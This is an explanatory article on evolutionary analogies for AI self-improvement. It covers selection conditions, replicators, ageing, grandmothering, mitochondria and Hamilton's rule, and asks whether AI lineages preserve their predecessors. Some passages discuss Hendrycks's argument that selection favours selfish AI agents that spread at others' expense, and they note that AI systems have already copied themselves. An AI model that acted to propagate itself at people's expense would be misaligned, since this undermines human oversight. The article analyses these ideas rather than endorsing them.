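# Evolutionary analogies for AI self-improvement: selfish genes, altruism and whether selection preserves agents

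## Replicators, organisms and what it means for something to survive

Evolutionary analogies for AI self-improvement are arguments that use the theory of natural selection to predict how artificial intelligence (AI) systems will change once they help to build their own successors. The main question is whether evolutionary theory gives any reason to expect that a line of AI systems will keep its ancestors or drop them. These ancestors are the older models from which the newest ones descend and, in a wider sense, the people who built the first models. The comparison dates back to at least 1863, when Samuel Butler wrote an essay that imagined machines evolving into the successors of humankind.

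Facts from biology can support either the view that selection preserves agents or the view that it doesn't. Many animals feed and defend their relatives, and some stretches of DNA have come down almost unchanged over more than a billion years. But nearly all the organisms that carried them are dead, and most species that ever lived are extinct. Which of these facts is relevant depends on whether the thing that survives is taken to be a gene, a body, a trait or a family line. Selection also differs from choice, because a process may favour some systems over others without any system planning to protect or discard its predecessors. Neither selection nor a system's plans determine whether keeping those predecessors would be good.

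Self-improvement means that an AI system changes itself, or designs its successor, so that the result performs better. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* lists the system's prompts, tool use, memory and underlying parameters as targets of current work. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call the process recursive when the system uses the improved version to make further improvements.

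A program can improve without reproducing, by rewriting itself and overwriting the old version. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that recursive self-improvement could cause problems, but "it is not replication", and Darwinian evolution needs replication. Darwinian ideas therefore apply to a self-improving line of programs only to the extent that something in it is copied, with differences that affect the copying.

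### The three conditions for natural selection

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles, given here with their usual short names. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation). Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce in a given environment (differential reproduction). Parents that contribute more than average to later generations tend to have offspring that do so too (heredity). While all three conditions hold, the population evolves. Many later writers use this summary, and they define an individual's fitness as the number of offspring or copies it is expected to leave.

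In 1985, Lewontin restated the conditions and called them both necessary and sufficient, in a passage quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. The chapter takes them to mean that if a population meets them, we should expect it to evolve. Whether a given population meets them has to be determined by observation. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls Lewontin's 1970 version perhaps the most commonly cited and proposes two new versions, each for a different use.

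An experiment that Lewontin cites shows molecules meeting the conditions in a test tube. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies it, and added RNA as a template. Copying errors produced mutants. When the mixture also contained a substance that hinders copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double, and a resistant mutant took only 2.0. Suppose a tube starts with 1,000 original molecules and a single mutant. After 41 minutes, the originals have doubled ten times, to about 1.02 million. The mutant has doubled twenty and a half times, to about 1.48 million, or 59 per cent of the RNA. After 82 minutes, if the ingredients last, mutants outnumber originals by about 2,100 to one.

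Nobody removed the original RNA molecules, and they multiplied a thousandfold in the first 41 minutes, but their share of the population fell from nearly everything to a minority. Lewontin similarly points out that two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if they divide at different speeds, so the definition of selection doesn't include a struggle over scarce resources. An old form disappears completely only when there is another factor, such as a shortage of room. The environment also matters, because without the hindering substance both kinds of RNA doubled every minute, and the mutant would have stayed at one in a thousand.

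Lewontin also left the mechanism of inheritance open, so it could be genes, other material in the cell, or culture. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) can therefore apply the conditions to AI, where agents could differ in their goals and planning ability, later agents could resemble earlier ones because someone adapted or imitated them, and some designs would spread faster than others. But conditions this broad don't specify what to count. In the test tube, the thing under selection, the thing that leaves copies and the thing whose structure lasts were all the same kind of molecule, but in animals they are different things.

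### Genes and the bodies that carry them

The biologist George Williams described this separation in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), and Richard Dawkins made the account, known as the gene's-eye view, famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). An animal dies, and its full combination of genes does not outlive it, because sexual reproduction shuffles the genes and passes only half of them to each offspring. But a short stretch of DNA can pass intact through thousands of bodies. Its sequence persists because cells keep building new molecules to carry it. Over long periods, selection therefore accumulates some genes and eliminates others through the temporary bodies that carry them.

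Dawkins called the two roles replicator and vehicle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) explains. A replicator is anything that cells, people or machines make copies of; the replicators that matter for evolution are those whose character affects how many copies they leave. A vehicle is the body or system that carries replicators and through which selection acts on them. When swift deer escape predators more often, the deer are vehicles and the genes that tend to make them swift are replicators. A lineage is a chain or tree of parents and descendants. Unlike the DNA in a chicken's wing, the DNA in its egg can start an endless line of copies. The chicken itself is not a replicator, because nothing copies it whole.

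A gene is called selfish if its effects raise the number of its copies relative to rival versions. The word does not imply a motive, since molecules have none. Some genes spread at their bearers' expense. Lewontin describes gene variants in house mice that end up in more than their share of successful sperm, but mice that inherit them from both parents die or are sterile. Such a gene gains copies through a carrier's sperm but loses them when the carrier's offspring die or cannot reproduce.

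Selfish genes can produce unselfish organisms. A honeybee worker seldom breeds and spends her life raising the queen's other offspring. Genes that incline her to do so can spread because those siblings are likely to carry copies of them. A formula called Hamilton's rule relates the fitness the helper loses, the fitness the recipient gains and how closely the two are related. Behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness and raises another's is called evolutionary altruism, whatever the motive. Organisms also need not want to copy their genes. A parent can love a child for its own sake even though selection favoured the genes behind that love, and people who use contraception limit the copying of their own genes. One therefore can't infer a vehicle's character from the selfishness of its replicators without knowing how those replicators come to be copied.

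Hendrycks also uses "selfish" without implying a motive. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an infected ant up a blade of grass for a grazing animal to swallow, bears no malice, and an AI that puts a person out of work need not either. But Hendrycks applies the word to whole agents whose behaviour spreads their information, often at the expense of others. The gene's-eye view alone cannot support a prediction that AI agents will be selfish in that sense, because it does not determine how the carriers of genes behave. The prediction also requires knowing what gets copied in an AI lineage, and how.

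### What counts as a replicator in AI

A current AI model is a large neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers copy the file of weights onto many machines, and each running copy is an instance. One could compare the weights to genes and the instance to a body. In a post on the forum LessWrong, bturtel makes the slightly more guarded claim that AI models "are–or embed–replicators". It matters a good deal whether a model is a replicator or contains one.

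Evolutionary roboticists decide in advance what the genome will be. In some of the studies that *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* discusses, it consists of the connection weights of the robot's controlling network, and in another it consists of the lengths of the robot's leg segments. Nobody has defined a genome in this way for the AI industry, and proposals for what should count as one differ.

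Weights are the obvious candidate for the replicator in a language model. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) sorts out the ways such a model could reproduce. An agent can copy the weight file exactly, but this produces a replicator that cannot evolve, because exact copies supply no variation. Other routes do allow variation. Mutations can alter the copied weights, or the copy can be trained further on text that varies between generations. A parent can also teach a child part of what it knows through its own output, or write a program that trains its offspring from scratch. These four routes pass on weights, text, knowledge and code, respectively. Hintze classes a language model that proposes changes to other programs in an evolutionary search as a source of mutation rather than a replicator.

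A new model that inherits no weights from an old one may still inherit other things, because, as Hendrycks points out, developers who train from scratch reuse effective architectures (the layouts of networks), datasets and training environments. On this view the replicator is a training recipe or design idea, which can spread between companies. Hendrycks gives an example from ordinary software. Microsoft issued the final version of its Internet Explorer browser in 2022 and turned to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. The company survived, but it replaced its old product with one that shared a rival's technology.

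Text can fill the role too. A prompt, the written instruction that gives an AI system its task, can pass from user to user and change along the way while the model's weights stay fixed. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) therefore want risk assessors to look beyond the model to the agentic system around it, which would include tools, memory and instructions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry take a still broader view in *Evolvable AI*, saying that components, learning rules and deployment conditions could all undergo Darwinian evolution.

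In their mathematical model, Lo and Zhao match heritable characteristics with "model or agent configurations", a generation with one cycle of improvement, and reproductive fitness with performance. Measuring fitness by performance suits a developer who keeps whatever scores best, but performance differs from reproductive fitness because the model that does best on a test is not always the one people copy most.

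*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes selection within a single network. Training starts from random weights, and the paper treats gradient descent, the standard procedure for reducing errors, as a selective force that strengthens useful patterns of weights and weakens the rest. It also cites a result that one form of trial-and-error learning follows, in the limit, the same equations that evolutionary game theorists use for replicators. The comparison is loose, because gradient descent adjusts one set of numbers, and a learning process can follow the replicator equations without having a population of parents and offspring.

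Vehicles are no easier to identify. A running instance carries weights, but so does a product with millions of users, and a company carries recipes and datasets from one product to the next. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) considers a partnership between a human and an AI device. Parents would pass their genes to a child and copy their device's algorithms onto the child's device, and selection could then act on the human and device together.

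Biologists have no agreed definition that would settle the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals to replace the replicator with a "reproducer". One version requires material to pass from parent to offspring, while a looser one requires only that we can tell who came from whom. Supporters of the two versions already disagree about retroviruses. A model that learns from another model's output is a clearer case, since only information passes between them.

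The barrier between reproductive cells and the rest of the body is also weaker in AI. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that evolvable AI could inherit traits its predecessors acquired and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Developers can train a successor on what a deployed system has learned, so an instance that seemed to have no descendants can still pass on what it learned.

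If a company trains a new model from scratch and retires the old one, a lineage has ended if the weights are the replicator, but has produced a child if the recipe is. Neither description shows that the lineage evolves in a Darwinian way, and Darwinian evolution is a matter of degree. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) want immediate regulation, but even they write in *Reply to Boudry* that the self-copying that AI systems have already performed is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

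### Four senses of preservation

The word "survive" is similarly ambiguous. An earlier form can persist as stored information, as a running agent, through inherited traits or through living descendants. A seed bank preserves a plant as stored information, even with no living plant there. A tortoise that outlives its young persists as a running agent. A long-dead great-grandmother persists only through her traits and her descendants, and either can persist without the other. A descendant may lack the ancestor's distinctive trait, and a trait can also appear outside the line of descent. Hendrycks gives the example of rival companies imitating TikTok's short videos.

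Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic, shows how much the answers can differ for a single system. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026, making it the company's first model to go through a full retirement process. The model persists as stored information, and Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

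Preserving Opus 3's weights does not keep it running as an agent, because a file of weights does nothing until someone loads it onto hardware and runs it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires models to free capacity for new releases, researchers lose access to the retired models, and the company hopes to make past models public again one day. Anthropic describes storing weights as a small, low-cost step, but says the cost of keeping models available to the public grows "roughly linearly" with their number, in a passage quoted in Häggström's *On model weight preservation*. A company can therefore afford to store every model it has made while running only a few.

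The promise to keep Opus 3's weights does not affect which traits later models inherit. Later Claude models may resemble Opus 3 in tone or judgement because developers reused its data or methods, and they could do so even if someone had deleted its weights. Whether Opus 3 has descendants depends on what counts as the replicator. If it is the weights, Opus 3 has descendants only if someone built a later model from them. If it is the recipe or the design, later Claude models that share it are descendants of Opus 3, even if none of their weights derive from its own.

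Natural selection bears on some of these four senses more than others. Heredity carries traits forward, and differential reproduction determines which individuals have descendants. An ancestor that is archived or still running affects selection only if it affects further copying. For example, a seed in a vault has no influence on its species' evolution until someone plants it.

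## Whether natural selection keeps parents and ancestors alive

The biological argument for expecting lineages to abandon their ancestors has three premises:

1. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more copies.
2. Keeping an ancestor alive uses food, space or effort that could go into producing descendants.
3. An ancestor that has finished reproducing gives nothing back.

If all three hold, lineages that drop their ancestors should outgrow lineages that keep them. The nineteenth-century German biologist August Weismann explained old age similarly. He thought worn-out individuals were useless to their species, and even harmful because they took the place of healthy ones, so natural selection had produced a mechanism in animals that eliminated them.

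Later biologists agreed with Weismann that ageing evolved but rejected his explanation. Peter Medawar, in a 1952 lecture that appears in *The Uniqueness of the Individual*, objected that Weismann had assumed that old animals were worn out, which was what he needed to explain. Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, added that decades of research had not found a death mechanism, and that very few wild animals would live long enough to die of one. Other things being equal, an individual that lives longer will leave more offspring, so selection should ordinarily lengthen life. Biologists still had to explain how decay could evolve even though it harms the animal.

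### Why selection lets bodies age

Medawar's explanation starts with a laboratory that owns 1,000 test tubes. Accidents break 10 per cent of them each month, whatever their age, and he imagines that the tubes reproduce at the same rate, which keeps their number steady. The tubes never deteriorate, but only about 28 in every 100 last a year, and fewer than one in 500 last five years. An inherited defect that made tubes fall to pieces at one month old would be catastrophic, but one that did so at five years would hardly change the population, because accidents would already have broken nearly all the tubes.

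A small advantage early in life can therefore outweigh a fatal defect later on. Medawar compares the ordinary tubes with a variety that reproduces at 11 per cent a month but bursts at the age of two years, and he reports that the short-lived variety grows faster. The sum is easy to check. A tube has a 0.9 chance of getting through each month, so over its life an ordinary tube can expect

0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1 offspring,

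and a tube of the short-lived variety can expect

0.11 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²³) = 1.1 × (1 − 0.9²⁴) ≈ 1.012 offspring.

Only 8 per cent of tubes reach two years, so bursting reduces the variety's expected offspring by 8 per cent, while the higher birth rate adds 10 per cent to the rest. The ordinary population stays level, and the bursting variety grows by about 0.15 per cent a month, doubling in roughly 37 years. A gene with both effects would spread even though it kills every carrier that reaches two years. The calculation includes no benefit from the places that burst tubes leave empty, so the result does not depend on Weismann's idea that the old make way for the young.

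The outcome depends on how dangerous life is. If accidents broke only 2 per cent of tubes a month, and the two birth rates were 2 and 2.2 per cent, each tube of the short-lived variety would leave about 0.42 offspring and the variety would die out. Williams therefore predicted that animals with low adult death rates would age slowly. Birds can fly away from many dangers, and they tend to outlive mammals of similar size. In his list of 45 bird species with reliable records of maximum age, the only two that could not fly, the ostrich and the emu, were among the four with the shortest maximum lifespans, although large animals usually live longer than small ones. Williams called this evidence meagre but extremely suggestive.

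Williams imagined a pleiotropic gene, meaning one with several effects, that hardens the bones of a growing animal and later hardens its arteries. Selection would favour other genes that reduced the damage to the arteries, but this pressure would weaken as the damage shrank, so some of it would remain. Medawar also described a simpler process, in which harmful mutations keep arising and those that act only at ages few animals reach can build up because selection is too weak to remove them.

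Hamilton (1966), in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection*, turned these verbal arguments into mathematics. In the notation of Rose, Rauser and colleagues (2007), in *Hamilton's Forces of Natural Selection After Forty Years*, the strength of selection on survival at age x is proportional to

s(x) = Σ e^(−ry) l(y) m(y), summed over all ages y later than x.

Here l(y) is the chance of surviving from birth to age y, m(y) is the number of offspring at that age, and r is the growth rate of the population. The factor e^(−ry) gives less weight to later offspring in a growing population, because each later birth is a smaller share of the population. The value of s is 1 until an animal first breeds, falls throughout its breeding life, and is 0 after its last offspring. In Medawar's steady population, s is the share of a newborn tube's expected offspring still to come. This share is 0.28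 at one year and 0.08 at two, which matches the loss in the example above.

The decline of the body after maturity is a very common result of selection, but not a necessary one. Hamilton concluded that no conceivable organism could escape ageing. However, *Hamilton's indicators of the force of selection* (Baudisch, 2005) showed that the force of selection can decline or increase with age, depending on how mutations are assumed to alter survival and fertility. Some species also show negligible ageing, according to *Evolution of ageing as a tangle of trade-offs* (Maklakov and Chapman, 2019).

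Thomas Kirkwood's disposable soma theory offers a physical reason for the decline. The soma is the body apart from its reproductive cells. Food is limited, and the energy an animal uses to repair its cells is not available for growth or reproduction. An animal that predators will probably kill within a year gains little from repairs that would keep it healthy for fifty years, so selection favours enough maintenance to keep the body working for about as long as the animal can expect to live in the wild.

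Field experiments support the idea that reproducing reduces parents' later fertility or survival. On the Swedish island of Gotland, researchers added nestlings to the broods of collared flycatchers, and the parents laid smaller clutches in later years than birds with normal broods. Bank voles with artificially enlarged litters survived less well. Genetic data on humans also support this idea. *Early menarche and childbirth accelerate aging-related outcomes and age-related diseases* (Xiang, Tanwar and colleagues, 2025) used inherited variants as a natural experiment and found that a genetic tendency towards a later first period or first child was associated with longer-lived parents and less age-related disease.

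However, a trade-off between early and late life need not be a trade-off over energy. Maklakov and Chapman describe experiments in which researchers reduced the activity of a gene called daf-2 in a nematode worm. Worms treated from the egg or early larva onwards lived longer but had fewer offspring early in life. At least in the laboratory, worms treated only after they matured lived just as long without losing fertility, and their offspring reproduced more than those of untreated worms. On this account, the gene's normal activity helps a young worm develop but later does damage, because selection late in life is too weak to reduce it. The premise that keeping an ancestor alive uses up resources is therefore true of the flycatchers but not of every animal that ages.

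Selection can produce species whose parents die after breeding once, such as the Pacific salmon *Oncorhynchus kisutch*. Williams suggests that this life cycle evolves gradually, starting when many animals die between their first and second breeding seasons. Because few survive to breed again, selection does little to stop bodies deteriorating between the two seasons, which makes a second breeding even less likely. Eventually a gene that helps slightly in the first season can spread even if it prevents a second. The steelhead trout, which spawns in the same streams, may be at an intermediate stage. It can return to the sea and spawn again, but in one population first-time spawners outnumbered all the other age groups together by five to one.

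When an animal reproduces by dividing, it is not obvious which piece is the ancestor. The flatworm *Stenostomum incaudatum* splits across the middle into a front piece that keeps most of the specialised tissue and a small, largely undeveloped rear piece. Williams cites an experiment in which Tracy Sonneborn followed both. Most of the lines he continued from successive rear pieces lasted for long periods with no clear sign of dying from internal causes, but every line of successive front pieces died out after producing a limited number of rear pieces. The older tissue aged while the worm's descendants lived on, as in animals that lay eggs.

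### When an older individual is worth keeping

An animal's reproductive value is the number of offspring it can expect to have from its current age onward, adjusted for population growth. Unlike Hamilton's s, it counts only animals that have already reached that age. A five-year-old test tube has the same reproductive value as a new one, since it breaks no more easily and reproduces just as fast. But selection has almost no effect on genes that act only at five years, because so few tubes last that long. The force of selection therefore predicts how well animals will be built to last, while reproductive value measures what a lineage loses when a particular old animal dies.

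Reproductive value can even rise with age. Newborn animals have a low value because many will die before they breed. Carp keep growing after maturity, and an old carp may produce ten times as many eggs as one that has recently matured. Rose and colleagues note that Hamilton gave examples of life histories in which reproductive value rises steadily while the force of selection on survival falls. An old carp is more valuable to its lineage than a young one because it can produce more eggs, not because of its age or its place in the family tree.

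Counting eggs leaves out the care parents give to offspring they already have. Williams argued that a person's reproduction isn't over until their youngest child can survive without them. He proposed that menopause might have evolved because a woman in her late forties could raise more surviving children by caring for those she had than by risking another pregnancy. The grandmother hypothesis extends this argument to grandchildren. If an older woman feeds her daughter's weaned children, the daughter can have her next baby sooner.

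A woman who stops having children while still fertile to help raise grandchildren must gain more than two extra grandchildren for each child she forgoes if she is to pass on more of her genes, because a child inherits half of them and a grandchild inherits a quarter on average. *Caring for parents* presents a mathematical model in which women divide their resources between their own survival and their fertility. If grandmothers give no help, the best strategy is to spend nothing on surviving past the fertile years. If they do help, menopause succeeds when their care adds more to a grandchild's survival rate than the rate without that care, which is a demanding condition.

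A simulation in *Grandmothering and cognitive resources are required for the emergence of menopause* gave a similar result. Menopause and long post-menopausal lives evolved under some ecological conditions when older individuals could invest in children who had already become parents, and the results supported the prediction that neither would evolve without that option. The paper also cites a comparison across mammals in which humans had shorter gaps between births than expected for a species of our size, perhaps because grandmothers helped. The simulation shows that help from grandmothers could produce menopause in a plausible model, and the birth spacing is consistent with such help, but neither result measures the effect real grandmothers had.

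Direct evidence is harder to interpret. Lahdenperä and colleagues (2004) found a positive effect of grandmothers in records of eighteenth-century families. *The role of menopause and reproductive senescence in a long-lived social mammal*, a 2009 study of killer whales, cites this result but calls the evidence as a whole inconclusive and limited to humans. Gemmill and Catalano (2017), in *Do post-reproductive aged females promote maternal health?*, write that it is controversial whether grandmothers ever raised fitness enough to affect the evolution of lifespan. A family with a long-lived grandmother may also have better food or more robust genes, so a link between her presence and thriving grandchildren does not show that she helped them.

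Some data appear to contradict the grandmother hypothesis. *Living with own or husband's mother in the household* reports that, across cultures, women who live with their mother or mother-in-law have fewer children. But couples may move in with a parent for reasons that also limit the size of their family. A grandmother might also improve children's survival without increasing the number of births. *A Theory for the Origin of Human Menopause* finds that definitions of the hypothesis have varied over time and between authors, so researchers do not agree on what they are testing.

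Long life may instead have evolved for other reasons, and menopause came with it. *Mate Choice and the Origin of Menopause* groups several theories of this kind, including some that start from human intelligence and social organisation. Long survival after menopause is also very unusual among animals, which suggests that the benefits of grandmothers' help seldom outweigh its disadvantages. In humans, this long survival isn't simply a product of modern medicine. *Evolutionary stability and the rarity of grandmothering* points to substantial periods of life after fertility in historical farming populations and in modern hunter-gatherers, although Williams thought that such survival was largely an artefact of civilisation, because only three of 173 Stone Age skeletons came from people over fifty.

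The premise that an ancestor gives nothing back is therefore false for a parent with dependent young, and may be false for human grandmothers. Even if the grandmother hypothesis is right, it explains only why a tendency for older women to survive and help would spread. A daughter who feeds her elderly mother gives up food and effort, and genes that incline her to do so spread only if the mother's help, or any further children the mother has, more than make up for the loss.

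### Replacement and coexistence

An ancestral type can persist after its original members have died, or it can die out while its descendants flourish. In Spiegelman's test tube, the original RNA kept multiplying even as its share of the population fell. The longest-running experiment of this kind began in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Each day, researchers transfer about 1 per cent of every population to a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose and discard the rest. Under this daily dilution, a type whose share keeps falling eventually dies out. Bacteria must double about 6.6 times a day to recover from a hundredfold dilution, and a type that doubles only six times loses 36 per cent of its numbers daily. In 60 days, it shrinks by a factor of more than 400 billion, enough to remove it from the flask. A faster-growing descendant that uses the same food can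 therefore eliminate its ancestor without harming it directly.

One population, however, split into two types that have coexisted ever since. They are called L and S, after the large and small colonies they form on certain plates. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* reports that L grows faster in the part of each day when glucose is plentiful, while S is better at surviving after the glucose runs out and at feeding on acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose. Each has an advantage when it is rare, so neither drives out the other. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that both have persisted for more than 14,000 generations, and that no single strain has arisen to replace them.

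In nine of the twelve populations, two lineages coexisted for tens of thousands of generations, even though the researchers had designed the environment to be simple. One possible reason is that a mutation's advantage can depend on how common the mutants are. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* found this for many early beneficial mutations in the experiment. When competitors change each other's food supply, selection can preserve more than one lineage.

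But this does not preserve the ancestor. L and S both descend from the original strain, and both have continued to evolve since they separated. The two niches persist, but a lineage that occupies one of them can be replaced by a relative that fills it as well or better. *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential* tested what happens when one partner is missing. The experimenters took S bacteria from about generation 6,500, soon after the split, and grew them alone in twelve cultures for nine days, or some 60 generations. Two of the cultures then contained a mixture of large and small colonies, which showed that descendants of S had begun to form a large-colony type without L present.

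### Conserved genes and mitochondria

Some of the clearest examples of long-lasting genes are in mitochondria, the structures in which most complex cells use oxygen to release energy from food. Mitochondria have their own small genome and need ribosomes, the machines that build proteins, to use it. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* (Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues, 2024) reports that every living lineage with a mitochondrial genome has kept the genes for two RNA components of these ribosomes, although some lineages now carry them in fragments. Copying errors arise in these genes as in any others, but the genes have lasted because cells whose ribosomes fail leave few descendants, so selection keeps eliminating new versions that do not work.

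Mitochondria are also the hardest case for the argument that lineages abandon earlier forms. They descend from a free-living bacterium that came to live inside another cell, and together the two gave rise to the eukaryotes, including animals, plants and fungi. The bacterium probably had thousands of genes for proteins. By the time of the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes, about 1.8 billion years ago, the mitochondrial genome had shrunk to perhaps 70. Today it codes for as many as 67 proteins in some single-celled organisms and as few as one or two in others. The human one codes for 13, according to *Mitonuclear Interactions in the Maintenance of Mitochondrial Integrity*.

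The mitochondrion has lost more than 99 per cent of its ancestral genes. Some disappeared altogether, but many moved to the cell's nucleus, and the cell now makes their proteins outside the mitochondrion and imports them. Human mitochondria contain more than 1,000 proteins, according to *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer*, so their own genome is a poor guide to what they are made of.

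Moving a gene from the mitochondria to the nucleus can save energy, because a cell usually has one nuclear genome but many copies of the mitochondrial one, so a mitochondrial gene requires far more DNA. Butenko and colleagues nevertheless argue that most transfers are slightly harmful at first and become established mainly by chance, in small populations whose mitochondria mutate quickly. Most major lineages have kept nearly the same mitochondrial genes for a billion years. Some of these genes code for proteins that are difficult to import, and others may need to be close to the reactions they control, but Butenko and colleagues think neither explanation is enough on its own. A gene's usefulness explains why the cell still has it, but its location may partly be a historical accident that is now hard to reverse.

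More than a billion years of shared ancestry did not protect the mitochondrial genome when cells stopped needing what it coded for. *MitoCOGs*, a catalogue of mitochondrial genes, finds that the protein-coding genes present in every mitochondrial genome all serve electron transfer, the process by which cells use oxygen to obtain energy. Some organisms that live without oxygen have organelles that descend from mitochondria but have lost the genome entirely, as *Single-Cell Genomics Reveals the Divergent Mitochondrial Genomes of Retaria (Foraminifera and Radiolaria)* notes. Butenko and colleagues know of no reliable case of such a loss among organisms that use oxygen.

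Whether the original bacterium has been preserved depends on which of the four senses of preservation we use. It has an enormous number of living descendants, its way of obtaining energy persists, and a good part of its genetic information survives in mitochondria and the cell nucleus. But it no longer exists as an independent agent, because a mitochondrion can't live or reproduce outside a cell and the nucleus controls most of its construction. Someone who wanted the bacterium's lineage and abilities to continue could call this a great success, but it would be a poor outcome for anyone who wanted it to remain a free-living, independent organism.

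The argument that selection abandons ancestors therefore holds only for those that no longer contribute, and even they may persist for a while if nothing displaces them. Hamilton's formula includes survival, fertility and population growth, and a fuller version would add the help an individual gives its relatives, but none of these quantities measures ancestry itself. An ancestor's kinship to its descendants affects selection only if its survival can still help produce more copies of its genes.

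## Altruism between copies, descendants and predecessors

Whether a behaviour counts as evolutionary altruism depends on its effects on fitness, whatever the motive. In Serious Science's *Philosopher Jonathan Birch on altruism in amoebas, Hamilton’s rule*, Birch describes ants that seal their nest from the outside at nightfall to protect it from predators. These ants cannot get back in and die of cold overnight. This is altruism even if they have no feelings about their nestmates.

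Kind behaviour often isn't altruism in this sense. A bird that feeds its own chicks raises more surviving offspring than one that doesn't, so feeding them increases its fitness. Two animals that hunt together aren't altruists either if both eat better as a result. Similarly, if people make more copies of an AI system because it is helpful, its helpfulness increases its fitness. It would be an evolutionary altruist only if helping reduced the number of its copies overall.

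Until the 1960s, many biologists thought that animals made sacrifices for the good of their species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, that tradition ended when George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that selection between groups is weak. Groups with many altruists may do better than other groups, but a selfish member of such a group receives help without giving any and leaves more offspring than its neighbours. The altruists' share of the group then falls each generation. Altruism can spread only if something directs its benefits towards other altruists, and kinship is the best-known way this happens.

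### Hamilton's rule

Suppose a rare gene makes an animal help its full sibling. As a result, the animal has c fewer offspring and the sibling has b more. Each offspring the helper gives up would have had a one-half chance of inheriting the gene, so helping loses c/2 copies on average. The sibling has a one-half chance of carrying the gene, and if it does, it passes the gene to half of its extra offspring, so helping adds b/4 copies on average. The gene spreads if b/4 is greater than c/2, which means b/2 must be greater than c.

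Hamilton's rule, published in 1964, puts this in a general form:

rb > c,

where r is the relatedness of the helper to the recipient. For full siblings r is one half, so an animal that gives up one offspring must give its sibling more than two. For first cousins r is one eighth, and the cousin must gain more than eight. An exact copy carries the gene for certain, so r is 1 and any benefit larger than the cost is enough. If helping costs one offspring and provides 1.5, for example, selection favours helping a copy but not a sibling.

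*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* found that the rule correctly predicted when altruism would evolve in a population of robots, even though the robots' genes had several effects each and interacted with one another, which broke assumptions biologists usually make when they apply the rule. This result helps answer the objection, anticipated in *Relatedness and altruism*, that the rule looks too simple for something as complicated as natural selection. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that the most general version of the rule defines r, b and c statistically and covers every case of natural selection, even when r is zero. This makes the rule very reliable, but biologists disagree about how much such an abstract result explains. To predict anything about a new kind of population, we need to find its r, b and c.

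### Why help usually goes to the young

A parent and child are equally related to each other, so relatedness alone can't explain why parents feed their children more often than children feed their parents. The difference comes from reproductive value, the further offspring each can expect to have. Suppose an animal has a parent who can expect 0.2 more offspring and a child who can expect 1.0, and it can save either one from a predator. Saving the parent is worth ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 of the animal's own offspring, and saving the child is worth ½ × 1.0 = 0.5. Saving the child is worth five times as much, so selection favours taking a much greater risk to do it.

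Hamilton combined relatedness and reproductive value in a measure called life-for-life relatedness. *Eusociality through conflict dissolution* generalises it to helpers and recipients of both sexes in a model of how insect colonies evolve. In human families, help usually passes from older to younger relatives. *An evolutionary perspective on kin care directed up the generations* reports that a child's reproductive value and relatedness to the helper generally predict how much help the child receives.

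But people also care for their parents and grandparents. The same paper notes that elder care is common, including among hunter-gatherers, and that some countries require it by law, yet few researchers have studied it from an evolutionary perspective. Some older people help with grandchildren in return, but families also look after those who can't, out of affection or because their culture expects it.

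The difference in reproductive value between generations could be much larger for AI models. Even if an old model and its successor were equally related to a third model in their lineage, the successor might run on thousands of machines and provide the starting point for later models, while the old one might never be copied again. The old model's reproductive value would then be zero, so selection would not favour helping it, even if the helper were an exact copy. But if developers still adapted the old model for cheap or specialised products, its reproductive value would be higher, and a tendency to help it could spread.

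### Relatedness to whom?

In the example of the siblings, r was the chance that the recipient carried the helper's gene. This works only while the gene is rare. When a gene is common, strangers often carry it too, and helping a random stranger does nothing to increase its share of the population. Biologists therefore measure relatedness against chance. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the formula

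R = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄).

Q is the probability that the helper and the recipient carry the same version of the gene, and Q̄ is the same probability for two random members of the population. In an example from *Sperm Sociality*, two versions of a gene are equally common, so unrelated people have a one-half chance of sharing a version and sisters have a three-quarters chance. The formula gives (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, the usual figure for sisters.

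Relatedness can also be negative, when the recipient is less likely than a random competitor to share the gene. Suppose 90 per cent of a population carries the gene and one individual is known to lack it. A carrier's relatedness to that individual is (0 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = −9, so in principle selection could favour harming the individual even if the carrier lost several times more fitness than the individual did. The same would apply to an outdated form that lacks a trait nearly all its competitors share, if it were still reproducing. If it will never be copied again, it has no fitness to raise or lower, and selection can favour removing it only to free the resources it uses.

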